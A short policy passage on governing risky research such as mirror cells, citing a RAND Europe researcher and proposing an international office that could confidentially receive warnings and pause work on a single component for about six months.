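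Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many of the people she consults think it is too early for rules. She asks which signs would show that it is no longer too early, and who is responsible for looking for them. When her team took scientists and officials through plausible scenarios, many who had trusted in self-regulation changed their minds. A biologist who had worked on mirror cells wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that her team had no mechanism to alert it to dangers outside its own expertise. She thinks it was luck that somebody noticed in time.

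Governments and large funders could agree to set up one office to receive warnings in confidence, with authority to consult experts from any field and to pause work on a single named component for perhaps six months. Before pausing work, the office would have to tell the affected researchers which combination it feared, in private if necessary. Research would resume automatically unless the governments and funders voted to extend the pause, so a false alarm would delay a line of work by six months rather than end it. Laboratories outside the agreement could ignore it, so for a capability that needs to be built only once, the agreement would have to include every country able to make the missing component.
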